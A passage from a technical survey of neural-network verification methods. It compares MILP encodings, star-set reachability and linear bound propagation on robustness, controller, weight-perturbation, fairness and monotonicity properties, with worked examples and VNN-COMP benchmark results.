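The absolute values in the objective need one extra variable per input, which must be at least ε and at least −ε. A binary variable for each rival class indicates whether that class's score has reached c's, and these variables must add up to at least k. Max-pooling can also be encoded with a few binary variables. The arctangent cannot be encoded exactly, so Cheng and colleagues approximate it with quadratic pieces, to within 0.0038. For networks that use arctangent, their result is only a lower bound on maximum resilience.

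### Branching on the small network

For the single input (0, 0), the program needs only one copy of the network. It minimises the largest change to either input, subject to a margin of at most 0. If both inputs can range from −1 to 1, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2.

A MILP solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves that this program's constraints on h are the triangle relaxation. For a given z, h can be largest when its two upper limits are equal, at b = (z − l)/(u − l), and this maximum lies on the triangle's upper side.

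At (0, 0) both weighted sums are 0, but the relaxed program lets each neuron output 1. The margin can then be as low as −1, so the program accepts (0, 0) as its own counterexample and returns 0. The solver has to branch:

| Case | Smallest perturbation | Attained at |
|---|---|---|
| b1 and b2 relaxed | 0 | (0, 0) |
| b1 = 1, b2 relaxed | 0 | (0, 0) |
| b1 = 0, b2 relaxed | 0 | (0, 0) |
| b1 = 1, b2 = 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
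| b1 = 1, b2 = 0 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| b1 = 0, b2 = 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, −1/2) |
| b1 = 0, b2 = 0 | none | margin is always 1 |

The answer is 1/2, attained at (1/2, 0). In the L1 norm, the two mixed cases give 1 rather than 1/2, so (1/2, 0) is the only optimum.

The last four rows are the cases that exact star splitting enumerates. A MILP solver can often skip some of them. Once it has found a counterexample of size r, it discards any case whose relaxed minimum is r or more, because that case cannot contain a smaller counterexample.

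### Why loose constants ruin the running time

The constants matter only until every b is fixed. Before then, they affect the relaxed program, which determines which cases the solver can discard.

Suppose the solver checks whether the small network is safe at radius 0.3. With the correct bounds for that box, l = −0.6 and u = 0.6, the relaxed margin is at least 0.1, so the solver finishes without branching. The relaxed margin can fall to −1.3 with the bounds for inputs from −1 to 1, and to −9,999.3 with M = 10,000. All three programs describe the same network, but the last two force the solver to branch. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the size of these constants as decisive for whether such problems are tractable.

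Cheng and colleagues take their constants from interval bounds. These bounds also identify stable neurons, which need no binary variable. For tighter constants, the "look-back" heuristic solves a small MILP for each neuron, covering only the two preceding layers. All the programs for one layer can run in parallel. Another heuristic makes the solver branch on early layers first, because they influence all later layers. When computing maximum resilience, the solver can also start from a known counterexample, which lets it discard cases from the beginning. Cheng and colleagues find this counterexample by picking one qualifying input and minimising the perturbation for that input alone.

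The 2017 experiments tested the encodings on 20 problems about single MNIST images, using networks with 100 or 200 hidden neurons and a one-hour time limit. With M = 10,000, the solver decided 12 of them. With constants from interval analysis it decided 13, but it was slower on seven of the 12 problems that both versions decided. Fischetti and Jo (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* that modern solvers already propagate bounds from the input layer, which may explain why the interval analysis added so little.

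With the look-back bounds and branching priorities, the solver decided 18 problems. It took 66 seconds on one problem with a 200-neuron network, where both simpler encodings ran for an hour without an answer. But the extra preparation is wasted on an easy problem. In one case, the naive encoding found a counterexample in half a second, while the improved one took 328 seconds.

Cheng and colleagues claim a speedup of about two orders of magnitude over a plain encoding. On problems solved with both encodings, the largest speedup was about 14 times. The claim can only be based on problems where the plain encoding timed out, and the true speedup on those is unknown.

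On a 200-neuron network, the parallel solver became faster with each increase from 8 to 32 threads, but 64 threads brought no further gain. Larger problems continued to benefit at higher thread counts.

For maximum resilience over all inputs, the networks were smaller:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | α | Φ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Agent game | 27 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.1 |
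| Highway driving | 30 | 70 | 4.0 | 11.35 | 422 |
| Highway driving | 30 | 70 | 78.0 | 69.91 | 86 |
| Highway driving | 45 | 70 | 13.5 | 7.62 | 124 |
| Highway driving | 60 | 70 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 2,247 |

Both tasks are simulations. The agent looks for apples and avoids poison, and the highway controller decides when to change lane or speed. The highway runs used 360 threads, but Cheng and colleagues still had to set α close to the highest value that any input reaches to shrink the search. They give no maximum resilience for an MNIST network. The strongest argument for the method is that its guarantee covers every input, but with α = 78 the guarantee applies only to situations in which the controller is extremely confident.

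### The same encoding put to other questions

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, use the encoding to check whether any input in a given set produces an output in a forbidden set. They prove that such an input exists exactly when the MILP has a solution. The solver only has to find one such input, so this form of reachability analysis does not compute the full set of reachable outputs.

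One test used a controller with 48 hidden neurons that balances a pole on a moving cart. Three requirements held. For the fourth, the solver took less than a second to find a state near the left end of the track in which the network pushes the cart the wrong way.

The number of binary variables did not predict the running time well. A query on a network that swings up a two-link pendulum took 47 seconds with 192 binary variables, while one on a text classifier took 40 seconds with 526. The text query was easier than it looks because Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and knew that a solution existed, and finding a solution is usually faster than proving that there is none.

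Fischetti and Jo look for the smallest L1 change that makes a digit classifier output a particular wrong digit. Changing two or three pixels is often enough. They also require the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% above every other score, so the distance they compute can be larger than the robustness radius.

Before the main problem is solved, a separate MILP computes the largest and smallest value of each neuron, moving forward layer by layer. This gives much better constants than interval bounds. On a network with 54 hidden neurons, the solver finished 24% of the problems within five minutes using its own bounds and 98% using the tightened ones. With 70 hidden neurons, the share rose from 7% to 67%. These times exclude the tightening, which is needed only once per network because the bounds hold for every possible image. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons still took an hour or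 more per image.

### Bounds for one image at a time

Bounds that hold for every image are reusable but loose. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) instead compute bounds for the small box around each test image. This makes many more neurons stable and gives the rest smaller constants. They also drop any rival class that provably cannot win within the box.

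To save time, their verifier tries interval bounds first and solves linear programs only for neurons that still appear unstable. It also keeps u and l separate, where Cheng and colleagues use one M for both. Tjeng and colleagues removed these improvements one at a time on a convolutional MNIST classifier at radius 0.1:

| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
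| All improvements | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Without the interval pass | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Bounds for all images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| A single M for each neuron | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3% |

The third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on computing reusable bounds. In the last row, computing the bounds takes most of the time, but the solving time alone also grows by a factor of more than 1,600.

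With all the improvements, the verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images and proved the rest robust. A strong attack had found counterexamples for only 4.11%, so it had missed some of the vulnerable images.

The classifier, which was trained for certification, has 4,804 ReLUs, of which only 121 were unstable on average. A network with the same architecture but trained on attacked images had 546 unstable ReLUs, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. The largest network in the paper has 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,900 of them unstable, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. That network was unusually large for a complete verifier at the time, but it misclassifies 73% of ordinary test images.

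Changing the network can also reduce timeouts. Tjeng and colleagues took a classifier with 500 hidden neurons and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The share of timeouts fell from 16% to 3%, while the test error rose from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs apply only to the altered network, so the engineer has to use that one.

### What a solver knows when it stops early

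If the solver runs out of time, it still gives upper and lower bounds on the robustness radius. The best counterexample gives the upper bound. The relaxed minimum of each open case is a lower bound for that case, and the smallest of these minimums, or the best counterexample if that is smaller, is a lower bound on the radius.

Suppose the solver starts with the known counterexample (0.6, 0) for the small network. It can then ignore all inputs outside a box of half-width 0.6, so both weighted sums lie between −1.2 and 1.2. The first relaxed program still returns 0. But after branching on neuron 1, the active case gives 0.2 and the inactive case 0.4, so the radius lies between 0.2 and 0.6. With the earlier, looser bounds, the same branching step did not improve the lower bound.

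Branching on neuron 2 within the active case raises the lower bound in both halves to 1/2 and finds the counterexample (1/2, 0). The radius now lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and one more branching shows that it is exactly 1/2. An engineer who stopped the solver after the first branching could safely specify 0.2, which is less than the 1/3 that CNN-Cert certifies without branching.

The same reasoning applies to the small programs that compute bounds on neurons. When the solver maximises z, it maintains a proven upper limit on z, which is a valid u even if the solver stops before reaching the optimum. The largest value found so far may be below the true maximum, so using it as u could exclude real outputs. Cheng and colleagues state that the bounds are correct only if the solver reaches the optimum. Tjeng and colleagues disagree, and they are right if u is set to the proven limit.

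When the solver times out on some test images, the share of vulnerable images is known only to within a range. On the 500-neuron classifier before the weights were removed, Tjeng and colleagues found counterexamples for 14.36% of images and could not prove robustness for 30.81%, so the true share lies between these figures.

### MILP in current verifiers

According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), many verification algorithms derive from the MILP formulation. But few tools now pass a whole network to a MILP solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the dominant approach as fast bound propagation combined with branch and bound, which all the top tools in recent competitions use.

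Liao and colleagues gave a full MILP encoding up to 10,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with only 500 hidden neurons, at radius 0.026. It proved 40% of the images robust, taking 6,100 seconds on average. α,β-CROWN also proved 40%, in 1,026 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust, so both methods left half of the images undecided.

The Hybrid MILP verifier first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to handle the easy images. For the others, it bounds the neurons one at a time with small MILPs. Each MILP uses binary variables to encode a few important neurons exactly and the triangle relaxation for the rest, so solving time grows exponentially only with the number of neurons chosen. To choose them, the verifier solves a relaxed program and uses the solution to estimate how much encoding each neuron exactly could improve the bound. This method needs about a sixth as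 many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

On six networks that were hard to verify, α,β-CROWN with a limit of 2,000 seconds left between 20% and 58% of images undecided. Hybrid MILP reduced this to between 8% and 15%, with average times from 46 to about 420 seconds. The largest of these networks has 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters. Hybrid MILP is sound but no longer complete, because it keeps the triangle relaxation for most neurons.

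Like α,β-CROWN, which uses MILP for small networks, other verifiers reserve it for the parts where it works best. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual cases of its branch and bound to a MILP solver. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, includes MILP among several techniques.

These tools rely on Gurobi, a commercial solver, for at least some of their work. Free solvers can do the same work, but more slowly. On an MNIST classifier tested by Tjeng and colleagues, Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

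## Which properties each approach can certify

Tran and colleagues argued in 2019 that a single reachable set can be used to answer many questions. Researchers have since used reachability analysis to certify controllers that run for many time steps, networks with uncertain weights, and decisions that should not depend on a person's sex or age. CNN-Cert and maximum-resilience computation, as published, only measure how far an input can move before the classification changes, so reachability looks like the more general approach.

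The objection is that most of these problems reduce to the ordinary verification question of whether every input in X produces an output in Y, which verifiers of every family can answer. If the objection is right, reachability analysis certifies no new kinds of property and only presents the same answers differently.

### Converting one kind of answer into another

A method that only answers yes or no at a fixed radius can also find the robustness radius by bisection. Using a radius to certify an arbitrary input set is harder. The small network has a robustness radius of 1/2 at (0, 0), so every set inside the box of half-width 1/2 is safe, but this radius is not enough to determine whether a set that extends beyond the box is safe. For example, the margin is at least 0.2 for all inputs with x1 between −3 and 0.4 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, and an exact verifier that accepts any box can prove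 this whole set safe in one query. The radius covers only the part with x1 above −1/2. One could cover the rest with smaller boxes and compute a radius for each, but in five dimensions, ten boxes per side makes 100,000 boxes.

We can use a reachable set to answer any question about the outputs for one input set. At e = 0.4, the margins of the small network fill the interval from 0.2 to 1, so we know that the margin never drops below 0.1 and that it falls to 0.3 for some input. A yes-or-no verifier can find the same interval to within 0.001 by bisection, with about ten queries for each end.

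The difference is larger with several outputs. The exact reachable set is usually not convex, so a yes-or-no verifier would have to divide the output space into cells and check each one. Five outputs with 100 divisions each give ten billion cells. The verifier can still check everything in principle, but in practice the engineer has to know in advance which conditions to check.

An exact star set can also give the robustness radius directly. For e = 0.6, the earlier calculation gave all the failing inputs as a few polygons. A linear program for each polygon finds the point closest to the centre, and the smallest distance is 1/2. This works if the box is large enough to contain a counterexample. The approximate star can't give the radius this way, because at e = 0.6 its possible failures include (0, 0) itself.

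### An aircraft rule as a test

The ACAS Xu properties are a good test because they are not robustness balls. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. For property 3, one of the rules against "clear of conflict" described earlier, X is a box of distances, angles and speeds. A counterexample is an input in X whose "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four, which can be written as four linear inequalities on the outputs.

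A star method adds the four inequalities to each output star and checks whether any point remains. A MILP solver adds them to its encoding of the network. Linear bound propagation has to show that some other score is always lower than the one for "clear of conflict". This is easy if the same advice has a lower score throughout the box. If different advice has the lower score in different parts, the verifier usually has to split the box and bound each part separately.

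A robustness radius or a maximum resilience, by contrast, can't show that a network obeys the rule. A network that advised "clear of conflict" in every encounter would be robust to perturbations of any size on every input, but it would break the rule everywhere.

But tools other than reachability tools can also verify such rules. The 2026 competition used ten ACAS Xu properties. Four applied to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems, with about two minutes allowed for each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which uses the same type of linear bounds as CNN-Cert, decided all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, also decided all 186, while CORA decided 184 and NNV 177. CNN-Cert is limited by the question it was written to answer, since its bounding technique also works for other questions.

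### Controllers that run in a loop

Closed-loop control is the strongest case for reachability. Here the network repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action that changes the state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe one time step as

next x = x + δ·(F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)

F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B determines how that output acts on the system, ε is a disturbance and δ is the step length. A reach-avoid specification requires every trajectory to enter a goal region and to stay out of unsafe regions throughout. Trajectories may reach the goal at different times, but the usual check is stricter and requires the whole set of states to lie inside the goal at the same step.

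Small errors can grow quickly because the output of one step is the input of the next. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller outputs u = −x/2, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. Each step halves x, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that bounds x and u separately adds the range of u, −1/2 to 1/2, to the range of x and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, its bound on the size of x is about 58.

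Star sets and zonotopes reduce this error because the state x and the control input u share coefficients. NNV and CORA can both analyse closed loops, and CORA is one of the strongest tools for doing so.

Akinwande and colleagues apply linear bound propagation to the same problem in their tool CLIPPER. It joins the controller and the dynamics of all time steps into one long computation, so it can bound a late state by linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. For nonlinear dynamics, it first encloses each function between two surfaces made of flat pieces on a grid, then replaces these with one plane below and one above, much as CNN-Cert bounds each neuron with two lines.

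If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron of the controller or the range of a state variable at any time step. Splitting only the initial states would correspond directly to splitting the inputs of a single network. On two problems with a fixed number of splits, allowing intermediate splits as well made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network controllers. The specification is false in four of these. The table shows the time in seconds to certify each of the other eight. OvertPoly is an earlier tool that encodes both the network and the dynamics as a MILP.

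| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported |
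| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

In the paper, CLIPPER solves 10 problems and CORA solves 8, but these counts include computing reachable sets for the false specifications. CLIPPER produced six certificates and CORA produced five. CORA's final sets were the smallest of any tool on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER.

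One reason is that CLIPPER reports the states at each step as a box. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide, and each further rotation can widen it again. Akinwande and colleagues think this wrapping error explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's heading turns. But CORA failed on two of the larger problems that CLIPPER solved, attitude control and an aeroplane with 12 state variables (one of the four problems with false specifications).

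These results show that a certificate for a controller needs some description of the reachable states at each step, but they don't support the idea that only set-based tools can certify controllers. CLIPPER computes this description with linear bounds rather than stars or zonotopes, and OvertPoly uses a MILP. "Reachability analysis" can mean determining which states are possible or representing sets in a particular way, and a controller certificate requires only the first.

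All the certificates in the table apply to discrete-time models of the systems. These models approximate most physical systems, and the proofs do not cover what happens between time steps.

### One inequality instead of many steps

A Lyapunov function can certify a controller without following it through time. The function, V, assigns a number to each state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the state approaches the target however long the controller runs. For the controller that halves x, V = |x| works because it also halves at each step, so the guarantee extends beyond the ten steps calculated earlier.

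One can check the condition by combining the controller, the dynamics and V into one network that outputs the change in V over a single step. Whether this output is negative for every state in a region is then an ordinary yes-or-no question, and errors can build up over only that one step.

The lsnc_relu benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 80 such problems about a controller for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. Each problem covers a ring of states for which V lies between two given values. α,β-CROWN decided all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. NNV, which uses star sets, found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any of the problems, even though the property is about control and the network has only six inputs. This is the clearest result against the claim that reachability tools can certify more.

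This comparison calls for some caution because the time limit was under half a minute per problem and the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck also decided all 80, and its techniques include zonotopes and star sets as well as linear bounds and branch and bound. The reachability tools did much better on a similar benchmark, cersyve, which has 12 problems. In each, the tool must determine whether a safety certificate for a controller holds throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. CORA and PyRAT each proved five and found all six counterexamples, while NNV proved one and found four. So zonotope methods can certify this type of property, at least in small networks, if they split the problem well.

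The quadrotor benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, which keeps everything in ReLU form. A proof about this network guarantees nothing about the real equations unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

### Uncertain weights

All the properties so far assume that the weights are fixed. But rounding weights to fewer bits changes them slightly, and so can faulty memory or an analogue chip. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a classification stays the same under every combination of weight changes up to a given size.

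Their method treats each weight change as a coefficient of a star set. Take the small network at the fixed input (0.4, 0), and let the weight on x1 change by α1 in neuron 1 and by α2 in neuron 2. Then

z1 = 0.4 + 0.4·α1 and z2 = 0.4 + 0.4·α2

This is a star with centre (0.4, 0.4) and basis vectors (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). If each change is at most d in either direction, and d is below 1, both neurons stay active and the margin is at least 0.2 − 0.8d, so the classification stays the same whenever d is below 1/4. The rest of the analysis is the same as for an uncertain input.

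With one perturbed layer and a fixed input, the star describes the layer's output exactly. If a later layer is also perturbed, uncertain weights multiply uncertain values. The result is no longer linear in the coefficients, so the method has to over-approximate it.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar as part of NNV3 on an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers, using 100 test images. They changed every weight in one layer by up to 0.2% of the range of that layer's weights, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. For layer fc_4, ModelStar certified 69 of the 100 images, while the baseline Certificated-Robust certified 13. The outcome is unknown for images that a method did not certify.

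This large improvement is in precision, since the 2020 baseline already certified robustness to weight changes. It did so by extending linear bounds designed for uncertain inputs, as Zubair and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work. The test does not include a current bound-propagation verifier such as α,β-CROWN, so it can't show whether star sets still perform better.

The same problem is also simple to give to other verifiers. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one neuron. If the input is fixed and the weights vary independently, the neurons' weighted sums also vary independently, so they fill a box. In the small example, each basis vector changes only one neuron. Zubair and colleagues prove that the box is exact in such cases and use it to save memory. A layer between two groups of 256 neurons has 65,536 weights, but the box needs at most 256 coefficients.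 Verifying the later layers is then an ordinary problem with the box as the input set, and any verifier that accepts a box could handle it.

This shortcut works less well for convolutional layers. One filter weight affects many positions in the image, so changing it moves many outputs together, a connection that is kept in a star but lost in a box. ModelStar handles both types of layer and can give each weight its own limit, whereas the older methods use one limit for a whole row or matrix of weights. This added capability comes from how the tool sets up the problem.

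### Fairness, graphs and video

NNV3 also checks two definitions of individual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the decision. The tool's definition of individual fairness also lets the other attributes vary by up to ε. Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks on census data, where the usual task is to predict whether a person's income is high, and measured the share of people for whom NNV3 certified the property.

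For a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, the share was 89% for counterfactual fairness. When the other attributes could also vary, it fell to 69% at ε = 0.05 and 22% at ε = 0.1. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons gave similar shares, but the average time per person rose from 0.7 seconds to 99 seconds as ε increased.

Formally, both properties are local robustness on a box with unequal sides, where the sensitive attribute may take any value in its range and the other attributes may vary by ε or not at all. If the sensitive attribute has only two values, evaluating the network twice is enough to check counterfactual fairness for one person. A certificate for each person does not show that the network treats groups equally, and Tumlin and colleagues leave group fairness to future work.

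Graph networks, which take a graph as input, need more adaptation. In a power grid, for example, the nodes are substations and generators and the edges are transmission lines. In each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) represents uncertain node and edge data with a pair of star sets called a GraphStar. If the graph is fixed, collecting information from neighbours is a linear operation that can be computed exactly, so only the ReLUs need an approximation.

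The paper reports tighter guarantees than CORA's on two standard graph classification tasks. It also reports the first certificates for a type of network that uses edge data, with both nodes and edges uncertain. This matters for power grids, where both the loads and the electrical properties of the lines are uncertain.

For a perturbation of size ε, the paper describes one coefficient for each type of node data, shared by all the nodes, so the values of each type change together across the nodes. The usual L-infinity perturbation lets every node vary independently, which would need a separate coefficient for each type of data at each node. With 24 nodes and two types of data, that is 48 coefficients rather than 2. If the software follows the description, its certificates cover only coordinated changes across the grid, not all perturbations of size ε.

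For a fixed graph, one can also write the whole calculation as an ordinary ReLU network. According to NNV3's review of related work, researchers have done this for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and others have used MILP. Those methods mainly cover node classification, while GraphStar handles more types of graph network without a special encoding.

The simplest extension is to video, where the property is the same local robustness as for still images. A VolumeStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are videos, and a three-dimensional convolution acts on them as an ordinary convolution acts on images. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on ten four-frame clips made from MNIST digits. It certified seven clips at each of three radii, 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, in about 36 seconds on average, and left the other three undecided. Longer clips and larger frames need more memory and time.

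These examples show that a star-set tool can cover an unusually wide range of problems. Tumlin and colleagues call the NNV3 experiments feasibility demonstrations. Most of the experiments have no direct competitor, so they are not evidence that other methods would fail.

### Relations between two runs

Some properties, such as monotonicity, compare a network's outputs on two inputs. If a network f predicts how long a machine part will last, more wear should never increase the prediction, so f(x′) ≤ f(x) must hold whenever x′ describes more wear than x. The reachable set of f doesn't show whether this holds, because it contains the possible outputs but doesn't identify which pairs come from related inputs.

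In the small network, increasing x1 never increases the margin, because both weighted sums grow with x1. At e = 0.4 the margin lies between 0.2 and 1 in each run. These two intervals alone allow the second margin to be as much as 0.8 higher than the first, so they don't prove that the margin never increases.

To certify monotonicity, a verifier can analyse two copies of the network together, with inputs x and x + d, and bound the difference between their outputs. Cheng and colleagues already used two copies in 2017, one with an undisturbed input and one with a disturbed input, to compute maximum resilience. Their MILP encoding could express monotonicity with changes to a few constraints.

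Approximate methods can fail even when both copies share their inputs. If d = 0, both runs are identical and the true difference is zero. But at an input where z1 = 0, the triangle relaxation allows h1 to take any value from 0 to e, and this value can differ between the copies. The relaxation therefore cannot prove monotonicity for the small network. Splitting the neurons in both copies removes the error and completes the proof.

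Until recently, the standard format for verification problems, VNN-LIB, made such properties awkward to write. Version 1.0 had no way to refer to several runs or several networks, so benchmark designers put parts of the property into the network. To compare an aircraft taxiing controller's output with a linear function of its input, they added a connection that carried the input values to the output and another layer that computed the comparison. For a network that plans power flows, they built the physical constraints, including sines and cosines, into the network.

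VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can directly express relations between several runs or networks and also allows nonlinear conditions. Ladner and colleagues report results for four new 50-problem benchmarks that exist only in this version. In the table, "46 + 4" means 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples, and a dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV |
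|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 |
| Smart Turn multimodal | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – |

The competition report does not yet describe these benchmarks in detail. The name "isomorphic" suggests a comparison between networks that should behave alike.

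Every monotonicity problem has a counterexample, so the near-perfect results show that the tools can find pairs of inputs that break the rule, but not that they can prove monotonicity when it holds. An older benchmark about networks in computer systems gives some evidence about whether they can. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its problems, compared with 163 for PyRAT and 31 for NNV, but the benchmark mixes monotonicity with limits on prediction errors, and the published totals do not separate the two.

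The isomorphic problems are a better test because most of them hold. α,β-CROWN decided all 50, while PyRAT proved 40 and CORA proved 28. PyRAT's developers say they could support these problems by using zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks. Both families can therefore certify relations between runs, and the tool based on linear bounds certified more of them.

In the cruise control row, α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs and PyRAT's 17 counterexamples add up to 51, but there are only 50 problems, so at least one must have received both answers. This is probably because the organisers give full credit to counterexamples that are valid only within a small numerical tolerance, without counting an opposing proof as wrong.

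### A comparison that would settle the disagreement

The evidence so far mostly supports the objection about kinds of property. Linear bounds or MILP have certified aircraft rules, closed loops, changes to weights and relations between runs, sometimes with better results than star sets. The other extensions reduce to ordinary questions on boxes or fixed graphs. Reachability tools still have a practical advantage, though nobody has measured its size, when they already support a type of network or when an engineer has many questions about the same inputs.

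A fair comparison would run every tool on the same networks and properties, written in VNN-LIB 2.0, with the same hardware and time limit. For weight changes, it would pass the box after the perturbed layer to α,β-CROWN and a MILP solver and count how many of the 100 images each could certify. It would also include graph networks rewritten as ordinary ReLU networks, and monotonicity problems where the property holds. If a star-set tool then certified properties that the others could not, even with ample time, there would be stronger evidence that reachability analysis can certify more properties.

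The comparison should also test the original argument for reachable sets by adding output conditions one at a time. On many ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition, NNV took about 20 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 2. If NNV spent all that time computing a reusable set, and checking each condition against it took almost no time, NNV would match the total time of separate α,β-CROWN runs at about ten conditions. This estimate is rough because NNV also searches for counterexamples and may try several approximations. The set would also have to be precise enough to decide all ten conditions.

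### What the network ought to do

No verifier can supply the property it checks. Properties are unusually easy to write for ACAS Xu, because its five inputs are physical quantities that an expert can use to describe dangerous encounters. But its ten properties don't specify the right advice for every encounter, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in encounters they don't cover. Six of the ten each apply to only one of the 45 networks in the benchmark.

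For images, where no such description exists, researchers mostly verify perturbation balls. To go further, they can use another network to produce the images. The distribution-shift benchmark connects a generator that slants handwritten digits to a classifier, so a small region of the generator's inputs represents many slanted versions of one digit. α,β-CROWN, CORA and PyRAT each decided all 72 of the benchmark's problems. But the proofs cover only the images that the generator produces, which may not include a real slanted digit.

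Language is even harder. The safeNLP benchmark uses classifiers that recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases, and converted each one into a list of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing all of a sentence's variations and required the classifier to give the same answer for every point in that box.

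α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof does not cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box. A counterexample is only a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that corresponds to it.

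## How large a network each approach can handle

Researchers also disagree about which approach handles large networks best. In the experiments described so far, reachability analysis scaled best. Star sets ran on VGG16, which has more than 100 million parameters, while CNN-Cert took over an hour per image on a seven-layer network and Cheng and colleagues computed maximum resilience only for networks with at most 70 hidden neurons. In VNN-COMP, however, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, won in both 2025 and 2026, and no tool built mainly on star sets finished above fifth place. These results are compatible, because network size is only one of several things that determine how much computation a proof takes.

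### What drives the cost

The computation needed for star sets depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons and the number of coefficients in the set. For exact analysis, it can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, which is why, according to Tumlin and colleagues, exact analysis becomes intractable for large networks. In the approximate algorithm, each unstable neuron adds a coefficient, which slows the later linear programs.

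The number of coefficients in a star also depends on how many input values vary. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, so it turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into about 3.2 million numbers. If only the three colour values of one pixel vary, the star has three basis images, which take up about 39 megabytes after this layer. If all 150,528 colour values vary, the basis images take up about 1.9 terabytes. Sparse storage helps in the first few layers, but it helps less in later layers, where each pixel affects more values.

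For linear bounds, a single pass takes the same number of matrix multiplications however wide the box is, so time and memory depend mainly on the size of the network. The usual limit is the graphics processor's memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights alone need about 4 gigabytes, and computing CROWN bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took 26.8 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the graphics processor that most teams had at VNN-COMP 2026.

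The paper tests two ways of sharing the work between two processors. Splitting the matrix multiplications halved peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, but it forced the program to use interval bounds for some hidden neurons. This made no difference on the shallowest networks, but on a six-layer network with 256 neurons per layer it shifted the output bounds by more than 700, making them useless. The other method stores half of the weights on each processor and assembles each layer only when it is needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks.

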